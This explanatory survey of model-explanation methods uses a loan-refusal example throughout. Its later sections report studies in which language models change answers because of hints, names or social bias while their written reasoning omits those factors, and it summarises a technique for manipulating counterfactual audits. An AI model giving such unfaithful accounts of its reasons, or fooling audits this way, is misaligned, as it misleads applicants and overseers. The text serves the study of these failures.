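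Mothilal and colleagues say that counterfactuals are always truthful about the model because they report its actual output. This is an advantage over LIME, but the search for counterfactuals doesn't always succeed. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) found that all of DiCE's results were valid on two credit datasets, but between 68% and 99% were valid on hospital triage data. A lender can catch the failures by running the model on each result before showing it to anyone.

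DiCE remains a common starting point, as in *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026). According to *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), nearly all existing counterfactual methods produce the same type of explanation, and researchers have not systematically studied the alternatives.

### Changes a person can make

A nearby change may still be impossible. Nobody can become younger, and an applicant can't undo a payment they really missed. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, define recourse as a person's ability to obtain a different decision by changing features under their control. They look for the action a that solves

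min cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = +1 and a ∈ A(x)

where +1 is the desired decision and A(x) contains only the actions open to this person. A(x) can rule out changes to age, for example, and allow someone to gain a doctorate but not lose one.

For linear models, the easiest action that would change the decision can be found by solving an integer program, an optimization problem that can handle whole numbers and yes/no choices. In the paper's experiments, a standard solver took less than 0.1 seconds to find this action or prove that none existed. For one person refused credit, a most recent payment of $790 instead of $0 would have been enough to change the decision.

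A proof that no action would change the decision can reveal a badly designed model. Ustun and colleagues trained several models to predict credit card defaults among 30,000 people. The models had similar accuracy, but some left part of the population with no way to gain approval. The researchers traced this to a feature that recorded whether a person had ever defaulted. They suggest recording recent defaults instead, so that people can eventually recover.

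In another experiment, the training data excluded people under 35. The median young adult then had to move at least one feature by 66 percentiles to get approval, compared with 14 when the training data included young adults.

These guarantees don't extend directly to neural networks. Ustun and colleagues note that a local linear approximation, as in LIME, might find workable actions for a nonlinear model but couldn't prove that none exist.

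### Acting in a world where features affect each other

Even a feasible change may be poor advice. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) gives the example of a bank that grants a loan when salary + 5 × savings reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 reaches $200,000. The nearest counterfactuals raise the salary to $100,000 or the savings to $30,000.

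But suppose people save 30% of their salary. A raise then increases savings as well, and the applicant needs a much smaller one. Karimi and colleagues calculate its effect in three steps:

1. **Abduction.** Work out what is particular to this person. Thirty percent of $75,000 is $22,500, so the applicant has $2,500 in savings from other sources.
2. **Action.** Change the salary to $85,000.
3. **Prediction.** Recalculate whatever depends on it. Savings become 0.3 × $85,000 + $2,500 = $28,000.

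The total is now $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000, so a $10,000 raise is enough. The lender's model alone can't be used to find this answer because it contains only the rule for granting loans, not the effect of salary on savings.

Side effects can also make advice fail. Karimi and colleagues describe a farming team who learn that their rice paddy would have a better predicted yield at a higher altitude. But moving the paddy uphill also lowers its temperature, which may cancel the benefit. Karimi and colleagues prove that, in general, changing just the features named in a counterfactual is guaranteed to produce the predicted result only if those features don't affect any others.

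They propose taking such effects into account when searching for the actions that require the least effort. For one applicant in a German credit dataset, the ordinary method recommended waiting six years, while theirs recommended waiting one year and borrowing $800 less. Among 50 refused applicants, the ordinary recommendations required on average 39% more effort for one kind of model and 65% more for another. These figures depend on the causal relationships the researchers assumed, which they fitted with simple linear regressions.

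A lender rarely has a full causal model. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a proof that recourse can't be guaranteed without one. It also describes a method that needs only a diagram of which features affect which and produces advice that works with high probability.

Wachter and colleagues reply that counterfactuals don't need a causal model to be useful. An applicant who learns that a missed payment led to the refusal can check whether the record is correct. Correcting a mistake in the record won't affect the applicant's income or debt, so the usual assumption that everything else stays the same is reasonable. The objection is much stronger when the lender presents a counterfactual as advice.

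### Small edits to a text

A counterfactual for a text is an edited version that the classifier labels differently. Removing "not" from "this movie was not bad" should turn a positive prediction negative. The analyst can measure an edit by the number of words it changes, but the edited text should also read naturally.

*Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (2020) trains a second language model, the editor, to fill gaps in texts so that they fit a given label. To explain a prediction, MiCE masks the words with the largest gradients and has the editor fill the gaps to fit the opposite label. It then varies the number of gaps to find a small edit that changes the prediction.

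Polyjuice, which Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses a language model to rewrite a sentence in a requested way, such as by negating it. It doesn't target a particular classifier's decision boundary, so the analyst has to run the classifier on the rewritten sentences to see which ones change its prediction. A language model can also write counterfactuals for its own predictions.

Fluent editors often change more than the analyst intended. An editor might turn "this movie was not bad" into "this movie was a boring waste of time". The edit is a true counterfactual because it changes the classifier's prediction, but it explains the original prediction poorly. We can't tell whether that prediction depended on "not" or whether "boring" would have outweighed almost anything.

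Undoing the changes one at a time would show which ones were necessary, but it can produce ungrammatical sentences, as can removing single words. Keeping the text fluent can therefore make it harder to isolate the necessary changes, so an analyst should look at the size of an edit as well as whether it changed the prediction.

### Rules that usually hold

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's *Anchors* addresses sufficiency. An anchor is a rule, such as "high debt and a missed payment", that holds for the input and nearly always leads to the same prediction when the other features vary. Its precision is the probability that the prediction stays the same among inputs that satisfy the rule:

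precision(R) = P( f(z) = f(x) | z satisfies R )

The method searches for a rule, called an anchor, whose precision exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 95%. Among such rules, it selects for high coverage, which is the share of inputs a rule applies to. Unlike a list of contributions, an anchor shows which other cases it covers.

In the loan model, the rule "high debt and a missed payment" has a precision of 100%. Suppose again that nine in ten applicants with a missed payment and short employment also have high debt. The rule "missed payment and short employment" then has a precision of 90% and would pass a 90% threshold, even though employment never affects a decision. It predicts refusals well because most of the applicants it covers have high debt.

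Anchors also estimates precision from a sample of altered inputs. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) points out that this gives no formal guarantee. In its experiments, most of the feature sets that such methods returned were insufficient.

### Proving that a reason is sufficient

A network verifier is a program that can prove statements about every input in a given range. Researchers use one to find a minimal sufficient reason, also called an abductive explanation, from which no feature can be removed:

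1. Fix all the features at their actual values.
2. Let one feature vary and check whether the decision could change.
3. If it can't, leave that feature free. Otherwise, fix it again.
4. Repeat for every other feature, keeping the free ones free.

For the refused applicant, letting the debt level or payment record vary could lead to approval, so the procedure keeps high debt and the missed payment fixed. Letting employment length vary can't change the refusal, so the procedure returns only high debt and the missed payment.

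The order in which the procedure frees features can change its answer. For the all-zero applicant, either low debt or a clean payment record is enough for approval, whatever the other features are. If the procedure frees debt first, it returns the clean payment record, and if it frees the payment record first, it returns low debt. Both answers are correct, so the lender again has to choose.

A common way to check the decision is to pass ranges through the network instead of single numbers. If A and B are fixed at 1 and C can be anything from 0 to 1, the hidden unit's activation is 1 and the score lies between 2 and 3. This proves that the model refuses everyone with these values.

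Ranges can also be too wide. The score can be written equivalently as 4A − 4·max(0, A − B) + C − 2. For someone with a clean record, B = 0, so the two terms containing A cancel and the true score is between −2 and −1. But a calculation that bounds each term separately gives a range of −6 to 3, which can't prove approval, so it might keep debt in the explanation unnecessarily.

An exact check avoids this but can take very long. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently as networks grow, and the procedure needs a separate check for every feature.

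Bassan and colleagues reduce the work by merging units that behave similarly. The smaller network gives a range of outputs wide enough to include the original's, so any reason that is sufficient for it is also sufficient for the original. The reverse isn't always true, so the first explanation may contain unnecessary features. The method then restores the network's size step by step and removes more features as the ranges narrow.

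*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that discards irrelevant features without having to choose an order for them. The paper reports smaller explanations and shorter running times than an earlier method, VeriX+, on networks it describes as medium- to large-scale. "Large" is by the standards of verification research, where networks are usually far smaller than current language models, so these methods are more realistic for a credit model with a few dozen columns than for a chatbot.

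The proof's coverage depends on how far the free features may vary. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) and *Slice and Explain* (2026) allow every value in each feature's range. This guarantee is strong, but it covers combinations that no real applicant has, so the reason may be longer than necessary. Bassan and colleagues allow only values close to the actual input. Their explanations can be shorter, but they don't show what would happen if an unlisted feature changed a lot.

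### Assumptions behind the advice

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, argue that these explanations involve more subjective choices than their exact definitions suggest. One choice is how to compare changes in different features. Suppose an applicant could gain approval with $8,000 more income or one more year in the same job. A lender that treats $5,000 as equivalent to a year would recommend waiting, while one that treats $10,000 as equivalent to a year would recommend earning more. Both scales could come from real data, but neither measures how hard each change would be for this applicant.

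The features may not correspond to separate actions either. Someone who follows advice to earn more by changing jobs also resets their length of employment, and may be refused again. A model might also favour people with two to four years in a job over those with five or more, so an applicant who overshoots the target could lose the approval. The lender could also show the applicant how to qualify for a high-interest loan when a different change would have led to a low-interest one.

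Barocas and colleagues also worry about what counterfactuals leave out. A method that looks for the easiest change may recommend paying off a credit card even when race or age counted heavily against the applicant. The advice would be correct, but it would suggest that the decision depended on something under the applicant's control.

Offering several counterfactuals and letting people state their own constraints would address part of this. Ustun and colleagues also suggest listing the features an applicant must not change, or recommending a slightly larger change as a safety margin. But Barocas and colleagues note that showing enough alternatives could eventually reveal the whole model, which lenders want to keep secret. Collecting enough personal information to tailor the advice would also invade applicants' privacy.

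### Hiding the easy way to approval

Searches that follow a gradient can stop at a distant solution when a much closer one exists. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, trained networks to exploit this. The search found a large change when it started from a person's real data, but a small one when it started from slightly altered data. In one illustration, the alteration changed a man's age by half a year.

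A dishonest lender could make this alteration only for a favoured group, and an auditor who ran the search on the original data would find that everyone needed changes of similar size. In an experiment on crime predictions for American communities, the average size of the change needed was 35.7 for mostly Black communities and 35.3 for the others. The alteration reduced the figure for the others to 1.8. Across four search methods and two datasets, it reduced the average by a factor of 1.8 to 20.1, usually with little loss of accuracy.

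The expensive counterfactuals were not false, since they did change the decision. The deception was in presenting them as the nearest ones.

Adding random noise before the search cut the advantage in the crime experiment to 1.2 times, but the manipulated network's accuracy fell from about 81% to 75%. Starting the search from a completely random point left an advantage of 4.3 times. Using fewer features or a smaller network also weakened the attack. The attack assumes that the model's owner knows which search method the auditor will use, though Slack and colleagues note that audit procedures are often public. They call for methods that guarantee the nearest solution, as Ustun and colleagues' integer program does for linear models.

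### When the model changes

Lenders regularly retrain credit models, sometimes because applicants have changed their behaviour in response to earlier explanations. Suppose the refused applicant spends a year paying off the debt, which would bring the score to −1 under the original formula. If the lender has since raised the constant from −2 to −0.5, the score is 0.5 and the lender refuses the applicant again, even though the explanation was correct when the applicant received it. Nearest counterfactuals are especially likely to fail this way because they lie just past the boundary, so a small shift in the boundary can put them back on the wrong side.

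Slack and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a counterfactual for one model may also fail for another that is equally accurate. Adding a safety margin helps when the differences are small, but the applicant then has to make larger changes, and no reasonable margin would cover a major change in lending policy.

According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues want the law to treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that applicants who make the recommended change get the loan even if the model has since changed. This would protect people who act on the advice, but the lender would risk approving loans that its newer model rates as bad. An expiry date on the promise would limit that risk, provided it left applicants enough time to make the change.

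## Pointing to the training examples behind a prediction

A network's weights come from its training examples, so retraining it can change a lender's decisions. The lender can therefore also explain a refusal by pointing to past loans in the training data. People often confuse similar examples, which are past cases that resemble the applicant's, with influential examples, whose removal from the training data would have changed the prediction.

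To illustrate the difference, suppose a lender predicts how many payments an applicant will miss by multiplying the applicant's debt, in units of $10,000, by a single weight w. The lender sets w to 1 because that value gives the smallest total squared error on its three past loans. The model predicts that a new applicant who owes $20,000 will miss 2 payments, and the lender refuses anyone predicted to miss 2 or more.

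| Past loan | Debt | Payments missed | Applicant's prediction without this loan | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 | 5 | 1.6 | approve |
| 2 | $20,000 | 2 | 2 | refuse |
| 3 | $40,000 | 3 | 3.6 | refuse |

Loan 2 has the same debt as the applicant, but removing it changes nothing because the model already fits it perfectly. The refusal depends on loan 1, whose borrower owed half as much.

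### Estimating influence without retraining

With thousands of past loans, retraining once for each would take far too long. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a shortcut from statistics. The influence function estimates how the loss on a test case would respond to slightly more weight on a training example z:

influence(z, test) = −∇L(test)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

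L is the loss, the measure of error that training minimizes. The gradients ∇L are with respect to the network's weights here, not its inputs.

- **The test-loss gradient, ∇L(test),** shows which changes to the weights would affect this prediction.
- **The training-example gradient, ∇L(z),** shows how the example pulls on the weights. The pull is stronger when the model fits the example badly, so outliers can have a lot of influence.
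- **The inverse Hessian, H⁻¹,** accounts for the resistance of the other examples. The Hessian H measures how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights move. If the loss hardly rises in some direction, a single example can move the weights a long way in that direction.

Removing one of n examples reduces its weight by 1/n, so the test loss changes by about −influence/n.

The same calculation works for the applicant's prediction, which rises by 2 when w rises by 1. With the loss defined as half the squared error, H is (1 + 4 + 16)/3 = 7 and loan 1's gradient is 1 × (1 − 5) = −4. Removing loan 1 should therefore change the prediction by 1/3 × 2 × 1/7 × (−4) = −0.38, and the true change is −0.4. For loan 3 the estimate is +0.38, but the true change is +1.6. The estimate is far off because the formula assumes that each removal is a small change, and loan 3 contributes 16 of the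 21 in the Hessian's sum. One loan among thousands would rarely matter this much.

A network with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries. Koh and Liang avoid computing the full matrix by approximating the product of its inverse and the test example's loss gradient. They can reuse this product for every training example.

The researchers tested influence functions on a model that predicted whether diabetic patients would return to hospital. The training data contained only 24 children under ten, 3 of whom had returned. They deleted 20 of the children who had not, so 3 of the remaining 4 had returned, and the model then misclassified many children. The cause was hard to see from the model's weights, since 14 of its 127 features had larger weights than the one that marked a patient as a child. But when the researchers measured how much each training patient influenced the prediction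 for one misclassified child, the four remaining children each had 30 to 40 times the influence of the next patient. The model was a logistic regression, though, not a deep network.

### What the formula computes in a deep network

The formula assumes that the training loss is bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point, and that training has reached it. Deep networks usually break both assumptions, because their loss has many low points and developers often stop training early. The loss may also be flat or curve downwards in some directions, so the Hessian may have no inverse. Researchers therefore add a small constant, called damping, to make it invertible.

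In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) compared estimated with actual influence in networks trained on a table of iris flower measurements, which were small enough to calculate the Hessian exactly. The rank correlation between the two was 0.97 with weight decay but only 0.51 without it. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers lowered it too. To measure actual influence, they retrained from the existing weights rather than from scratch, which should have favoured the formula.

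Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced most of the mismatch between influence estimates and actual retraining to three causes. Retraining from scratch can end at a different minimum of the training loss. Damping keeps the estimate close to the original weights. If the original training stopped early, retraining may change the network because it trains for longer. Errors from the formula's approximations were much smaller.

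They found that the formula closely matches the effect of a different change to the network. Starting from the trained weights, this change makes the network fit the chosen example worse while keeping its weights and other predictions close to what they were. For a handwritten-digit classifier with two hidden layers, influence estimates had a correlation of −0.55 with the results of retraining from scratch, 0.22 with those of retraining from the existing weights, and 0.98 with those of this adjustment.

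An influence score from a deep credit model estimates how the prediction would shift if a training loan's effect on the network were partly removed. Bae and colleagues argue that this may be enough to find mislabelled examples. It doesn't justify telling an applicant that the lender would have approved the application if the model had been trained without that loan.

### Testing attributions by retraining

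Researchers often judge these methods by looking at the examples they select, but an example that looks relevant may have had no effect. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, proposed a test called the linear datamodeling score, or LDS:

1. Draw random subsets of the training data and train a network on each.
2. Record each network's output for the case under study.
3. Predict each output by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in that subset.
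4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs.

A score of 1 means that the method put the outputs in the right order, even if it got the sizes wrong. If each subset leaves out one of the three loans above, the influence estimates (−0.38, 0 and 0.38) score 1 against the true changes (−0.4, 0 and 1.6), although the last estimate is about a quarter of the true change.

One way to get a high LDS is to train networks on tens of thousands of subsets of the training data and fit a linear model to their outputs. This linear model, called a datamodel, resembles a LIME explanation with training examples in place of words. TRAK approximates this with much less computation. It treats the network as a logistic regression on its own gradients, compresses the gradients by random projection, and averages over a few trained networks. Park and colleagues report that it can match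 datamodels while running 100 to 1,000 times faster, on an image task and on a language task with BERT.

*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) analyses TRAK's errors mathematically. Treating the network as linear causes substantial error but still separates highly influential examples from unimportant ones. Compressing the gradients too far can destroy that distinction. The proofs only cover models with fewer weights than training examples, which excludes many modern networks.

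In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) calculate the influence function exactly by working backwards through every step of training. They fix the starting weights and the order of the training data, so the result applies to one particular network. This suits a refused loan applicant, who wants to know about the network that made the decision rather than the average of the networks the lender might have trained.

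In one experiment, they fine-tuned a large language model, Gemma-2B, on examples of instructions paired with answers, then predicted how removing a random 1% of these examples would change the model's loss on exam questions. MAGIC had an LDS of 0.97, while TRAK and another approximation, EK-FAC, did no better than chance. On an image classifier, MAGIC scored 0.96 and the earlier methods about 0.25. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the earlier methods, because they are designed to predict the average over many training runs. The Gemma result also covers only the fine-tuning examples, not the much larger body of text the model was trained on earlier.

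MAGIC becomes less accurate when a larger share of the data, such as 20%, is removed. It also requires training to be smooth, meaning that small changes in an example's weight must have predictable effects. Developers may have to adjust their training procedure to achieve this.

The main obstacle is that explaining each prediction takes 3 to 5 times as much computation as training the network, so explaining 1,000 refusals would take the computation of 3,000 to 5,000 training runs. TRAK and EK-FAC are slower for a single prediction, but the computation they need barely grows with the number of predictions.

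*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces this computation by studying many predictions together. One backward pass through training can measure a weighted combination of each training example's influences on several predictions. If the predictions depend on much the same training examples, a few well-chosen combinations are enough to estimate the influences on each prediction. The paper's MAGE method is designed to recover the influence values themselves, and its SPELL method to get a high LDS. Both did better than existing alternatives with the same number of passes on an image classifier and a language model with 92 million weights.

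### When highlighted words miss the reason

Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, compared influential examples with word highlighting. They trained BERT on 10,000 examples for each of two tasks, judging whether a film review was positive and deciding whether one sentence follows from another (language inference). They highlighted words using gradient times input.

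The influence scores were first checked by removing a tenth of the training examples and retraining the network. The table gives the average change in the network's confidence in its original prediction.

| Examples removed | Film reviews | Language inference |
|---|---|---|
| Most supportive of the prediction | −6.0% | −11.6% |
| Most opposed to it | +0.2% | +2.0% |
| Least influential | −1.3% | +1.0% |
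| Random | −1.7% | +0.1% |

The supportive examples clearly mattered as a group. But producing these changes required removing 1,000 of them, so the table provides little evidence about how accurate any single example's score is.

On film reviews, the two kinds of explanation agreed. Training examples that contained the most highlighted word tended to have more influence on the prediction. On language inference, such examples tended to have less influence, and the influential examples revealed something the highlighting did not.

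In one case, BERT correctly decided that "The secretary encouraged the manager" follows from "The manager was encouraged by the secretary". Highlighting gave each word a score, and the scores were consistent with BERT having understood the grammar. But in all of the most influential training pairs, the two sentences shared many words, as in "Inverse price caps" and "Inward caps on price", and none of the pairs had anything to do with secretaries or managers. This suggests that BERT was relying on shared words, a shortcut that would also lead it to wrongly accept "The manager encouraged the secretary". Scores for separate words can't easily show this shortcut because it depends on a relation between the two sentences.

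Han and colleagues then added "not" to the second sentence of similar test pairs. The link between influence and shared words became much weaker, and training pairs containing negation became more influential. This fits the idea that the network uses both cues. They caution that finding a pattern in the influential examples is necessary but not sufficient to show that the network exploited it. They also had to limit the size of the training sets, and each prediction still took about ten minutes to explain.

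### Networks that compare cases

A prototype network stores a set of typical cases, called prototypes. It measures how similar a new input is to each one and multiplies the similarities by learned weights to get the class scores. The prediction therefore depends on the prototypes, whereas it may not depend on a similar case that someone looks up afterwards.

*This Reads Like That* (Fanconi, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2023) applies a prototype network to text. A pretrained language model turns each sentence into an embedding, and during training the network regularly replaces each prototype with the nearest training sentence of the same class, so users can read the prototypes. For a review that called a film "insufferable", the most important prototype was a training review that began "Plodding, poorly written, murky and weakly acted".

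The network also learns which coordinates of the embedding to compare:

similarity(u, v) = Σ wᵢuᵢvᵢ / ( √(Σ wᵢuᵢ²) · √(Σ wᵢvᵢ²) )

Suppose the first coordinate represents praise and the second represents genre. A favourable review of a comedy might be (1, 1) and a favourable review of a thriller (1, −1). With equal weights their similarity is 0, but it rises to 1 if the network learns to give genre a weight of 0. On news articles, learning the weights raised the accuracy of the BERT version from 79% to 86%.

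Fanconi and colleagues acknowledge that their network is less accurate than the best ordinary classifiers, and that the language model producing the embeddings remains a black box. Users can see which sentence the network rated as similar, but not how the language model produced the embeddings behind that rating. To help, they use a form of occlusion to highlight the words that contribute most to the similarity.

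*P2ExNet* (Mercier, Dengel and Ahmed, 2020) uses short stretches of time series as prototypes, so an explanation can point to a particular part of a heart trace or a machine's power use. It was more accurate than an ordinary network of similar design on four of eight datasets and less accurate on the other four. The differences ranged from 6 percentage points worse for P2ExNet on detecting anomalies to 7 points better on identifying electrical devices.

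The researchers also replaced part of each series with a prototype. The network gave the same answer in 82% to nearly 100% of cases, depending on the dataset, when the prototype was the one that best supported the prediction. With an opposing prototype, this fell to between 9% and 63%. So the prototypes carried much of the information that the network used, although the replacements often covered half of the series or more.

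### Would a stranger's file help?

Suppose the lender explains the original loan model's refusal by showing the applicant the file of a past borrower who defaulted and who also had high debt, a missed payment and a short time in work. The applicant may find this convincing, but it doesn't show which of the three features mattered. Prototypes helped people predict a model's output in one simulation test, but an applicant who sees a single file has much less information.

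Two contrasting files would help more. The model might also refuse someone with the same debt and payment record who has worked longer, but approve someone with the same debt and time in work who has no missed payment. The pair would show that the missed payment mattered to the decision and the short employment didn't. But the lender could say this directly with a counterfactual, without showing anyone else's finances. Removing names might not protect the people in the files, because a few dozen columns can be enough to identify someone.

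An influential file is even less useful to the applicant. In the example with three past loans, the refusal depended on a borrower with half the applicant's debt who had missed five payments. The applicant can't check or change that file, and might reasonably object to being refused because of it.

But the lender can check the record. If the borrower had really missed one payment and someone had typed 5 by mistake, correcting the record would lower the applicant's prediction from 2 to 1.6, and the lender would approve the loan. Koh and Liang tested this way of finding errors on 4,147 emails after deliberately mislabeling a tenth of them. Checking the most influential emails first repaired the data faster than checking at random or starting with those the model fitted worst.

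## The model's own account of its reasons

If the lender's classifier is a language model, the applicant can also ask it why it refused the loan. The model's answer, called a self-explanation, is in ordinary sentences and requires no special software or access to the network's internals. Language models learn from text in which people give reasons for many kinds of decisions, so they can write a plausible reason for a refusal even if that reason played no part in the decision.

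### What would make a stated reason true

An extracted rationale consists of words selected from the input, such as "not bad" in "this movie was not bad". Some systems build this selection into the classifier. A selector network picks the words, and a separate network chooses the label from those words alone. But the selector receives the whole text, so the label can still depend indirectly on the other words. If the selector picked "this" from every positive review and "was" from every negative one, the labels could all be right while the rationales revealed nothing about what made a review positive. When a language model simply lists the words that were important to its label, there is no guarantee that the label depends on them at all. An analyst can check whether it does by removing those words.

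A model can also write out its reasoning before it answers, which researchers call a chain of thought. A language model produces one token at a time and takes everything it has written so far as input, so the reasoning can influence the answer. The reasoning explains the answer only if it has this influence and leaves out nothing else that influenced the answer. Suppose an applicant's name makes a model more likely to refuse the application, and the model then writes three paragraphs about debt that end in a refusal. The answer may well depend on those paragraphs, but a reader would not learn from them that the name also had an influence.

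A justification written after the answer can't have influenced it, so *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) classes self-explanations as post-hoc. An accurate report is still possible because the model can draw on its activations from the earlier text. But the model also has the application and the decision as input, which is enough to make up a plausible reason. The justification is true only if the decision depended on the factors it names.

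### Changing a factor and reading the explanation

Most tests of self-explanations follow the same steps:

1. Collect the model's answer and its explanation.
2. Add or change one factor in the input and leave the rest alone.
3. Run the model again and see whether the answer changes.
4. Check whether the explanation mentions that factor.

Suppose a language model makes the same decisions as the loan model and explains the refusal by citing high debt and short employment. Lengthening the applicant's employment doesn't change the refusal, but removing the missed payment leads to approval. The explanation therefore includes a factor that made no difference to the decision and omits one that did.

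*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) introduced two early tests. The first inserts a reason that changes the prediction and checks whether the explanation mentions it. The second builds a new input from only the stated reasons and checks whether the prediction stays the same. The explanation above fails this test too, because an application with high debt and short employment but no missed payment would succeed.

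*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) was among the first papers to document the problem. According to *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness et al., 2025), one of its tasks used ambiguous questions about two people from different social groups. Turpin and colleagues added weak evidence, such as what each person was doing, that made one choice or the other slightly more plausible. Models could then use this evidence to justify a choice that really came from social bias, and some of their explanations did hide the bias in this way.

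### Hints that go unmentioned

In many later tests, the planted factor is a hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses a typical design. The researchers record a model's answer to a multiple-choice question, then add a sentence claiming that a Stanford professor favours a different, randomly chosen option. They keep only the cases where the model switches to the professor's answer, since the hint clearly mattered there. Another language model then judges whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint. A keyword search would be less reliable, because the reasoning might mention the professor only in a final check that had no effect on the answer.

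Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, applied this kind of test to reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought. The models sometimes changed their answers because of a hint without mentioning it. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports a larger test on newer models and uses two methods to judge whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. The table gives the share of cases in which it did, according to each method.

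| Type of hint | Cases | Judged by Claude Sonnet | Alternative scoring pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Sycophancy | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grader | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unethical | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

According to Sonnet's scores, models on average acknowledged hints that involved breaking rules (the grader and unethical types) more often than hints that applied social pressure (consistency and sycophancy). Rates differed widely between models. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, acknowledged only 16.7% of consistency hints.

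But the scoring method matters about as much as the type of hint. Sycophancy hints have the second-lowest rate in one column and the highest in the other, so a single figure for how often models report using hints means little without an exact definition of what counts as reporting it.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* also objects to the test itself, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This is a fair objection to the word "unfaithful", because every explanation leaves something out, and one that omits the hint may still correctly report other steps that led to the answer. But such an explanation is less useful to someone who wants to know about the omitted factor. For example, an applicant who asks whether their name counted against them needs an explanation that would mention the name if it had.

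### Measuring the effect of each fact

Hints are artificial, so Matton and colleagues study facts that are already part of the question. In one example, GPT-3.5 compared two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. After the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality but never gender.

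Their method uses another language model to list the concepts in a question, such as the candidates' ages, and to rewrite the question with one concept altered or removed. The effect of a concept is the average difference between the model's answers to the altered and original questions:

effect = average of Σ p(y) · ln( p(y) / q(y) )

where the sum runs over the possible answers y, p(y) is the probability of y after the change, and q(y) is its probability before. The effect is zero if the probabilities stay the same. The researchers also record how often the explanations cite each concept as a reason. Their faithfulness score is the correlation between the effects and these citation rates.

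In the loan model, removing high debt lowers the probability of refusal from 95% to 27%, an effect of 1.66. Removing the missed payment has the same effect, while removing short employment has an effect of only 0.04. The correlation is −0.5 if the explanations always cite debt and employment but never the missed payment, and 1 if they always cite debt and the missed payment but never employment.

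Matton and colleagues applied the method to 30 of the social-bias questions and 30 questions from medical licensing exams, with 50 responses to each question.

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social-bias questions | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Medical questions | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The ranking of the models is uncertain because there are so few questions. On the social-bias questions, the plausible range is 0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 and 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o.

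The individual cases are more informative. In one question, a rich man and a low-income man help with a bake sale, and the model is asked who is incompetent. GPT-4o nearly always declined to choose, and it never mentioned the men's incomes in its explanations. But when the researchers removed the incomes, it often chose the man who had asked for help. The incomes were evidently part of why it declined, probably because developers train models to avoid judgements about social groups.

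GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on the same question, even though its explanations cited the men's incomes, which had an effect of 0.28, only 2% of the time. The score was high because the explanations always cited the men's tasks, which had a slightly larger effect. A good correlation therefore doesn't rule out the omission that an auditor would most want to find.

One medical question described a young woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice. Her mental state on arrival affected Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers more than any other fact in the question, but it never appeared in the model's explanations. The explanations always included her vital signs, which had about a fifth of the effect, so a doctor who checked only the stated evidence would have missed the fact that most influenced the answer.

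The method depends on the rewritten questions, which sometimes contain errors. It can also fail when concepts are correlated, for the same reason that removing one of two correlated columns can be misleading.

### Résumés and missing reasons

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, ran a similar test on hiring. They changed the names on real résumés from people in information technology to suggest a different race or gender, then asked language models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. The models showed little bias with simple prompts. When the prompts included realistic details, such as a description of the company or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups. The differences consistently favoured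 Black candidates over White candidates and women over men.

Asking the models to reason didn't reliably remove the bias. When the prompt described Meta as the employer, three commercial models were biased if they answered only yes or no, but not if they reasoned first. The bias returned when the researchers also told them to be highly selective.

The written reasoning did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks searched it for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and neither check found any mention of race or gender. They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet, a model trained for reasoning, in a setting where it chose to interview Black and female candidates 10% to 11% more often. Changing the demographic signal changed the decision for 63 résumés, but none of the reasoning mentioned race or gender.

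One reversed decision would be weak evidence of bias, because a borderline decision can change for almost any reason. But the differences were consistently in the same direction, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Removing names might not prevent these differences, because models also favoured candidates who listed an affiliation with a historically Black college over those who listed Georgetown or Emory.

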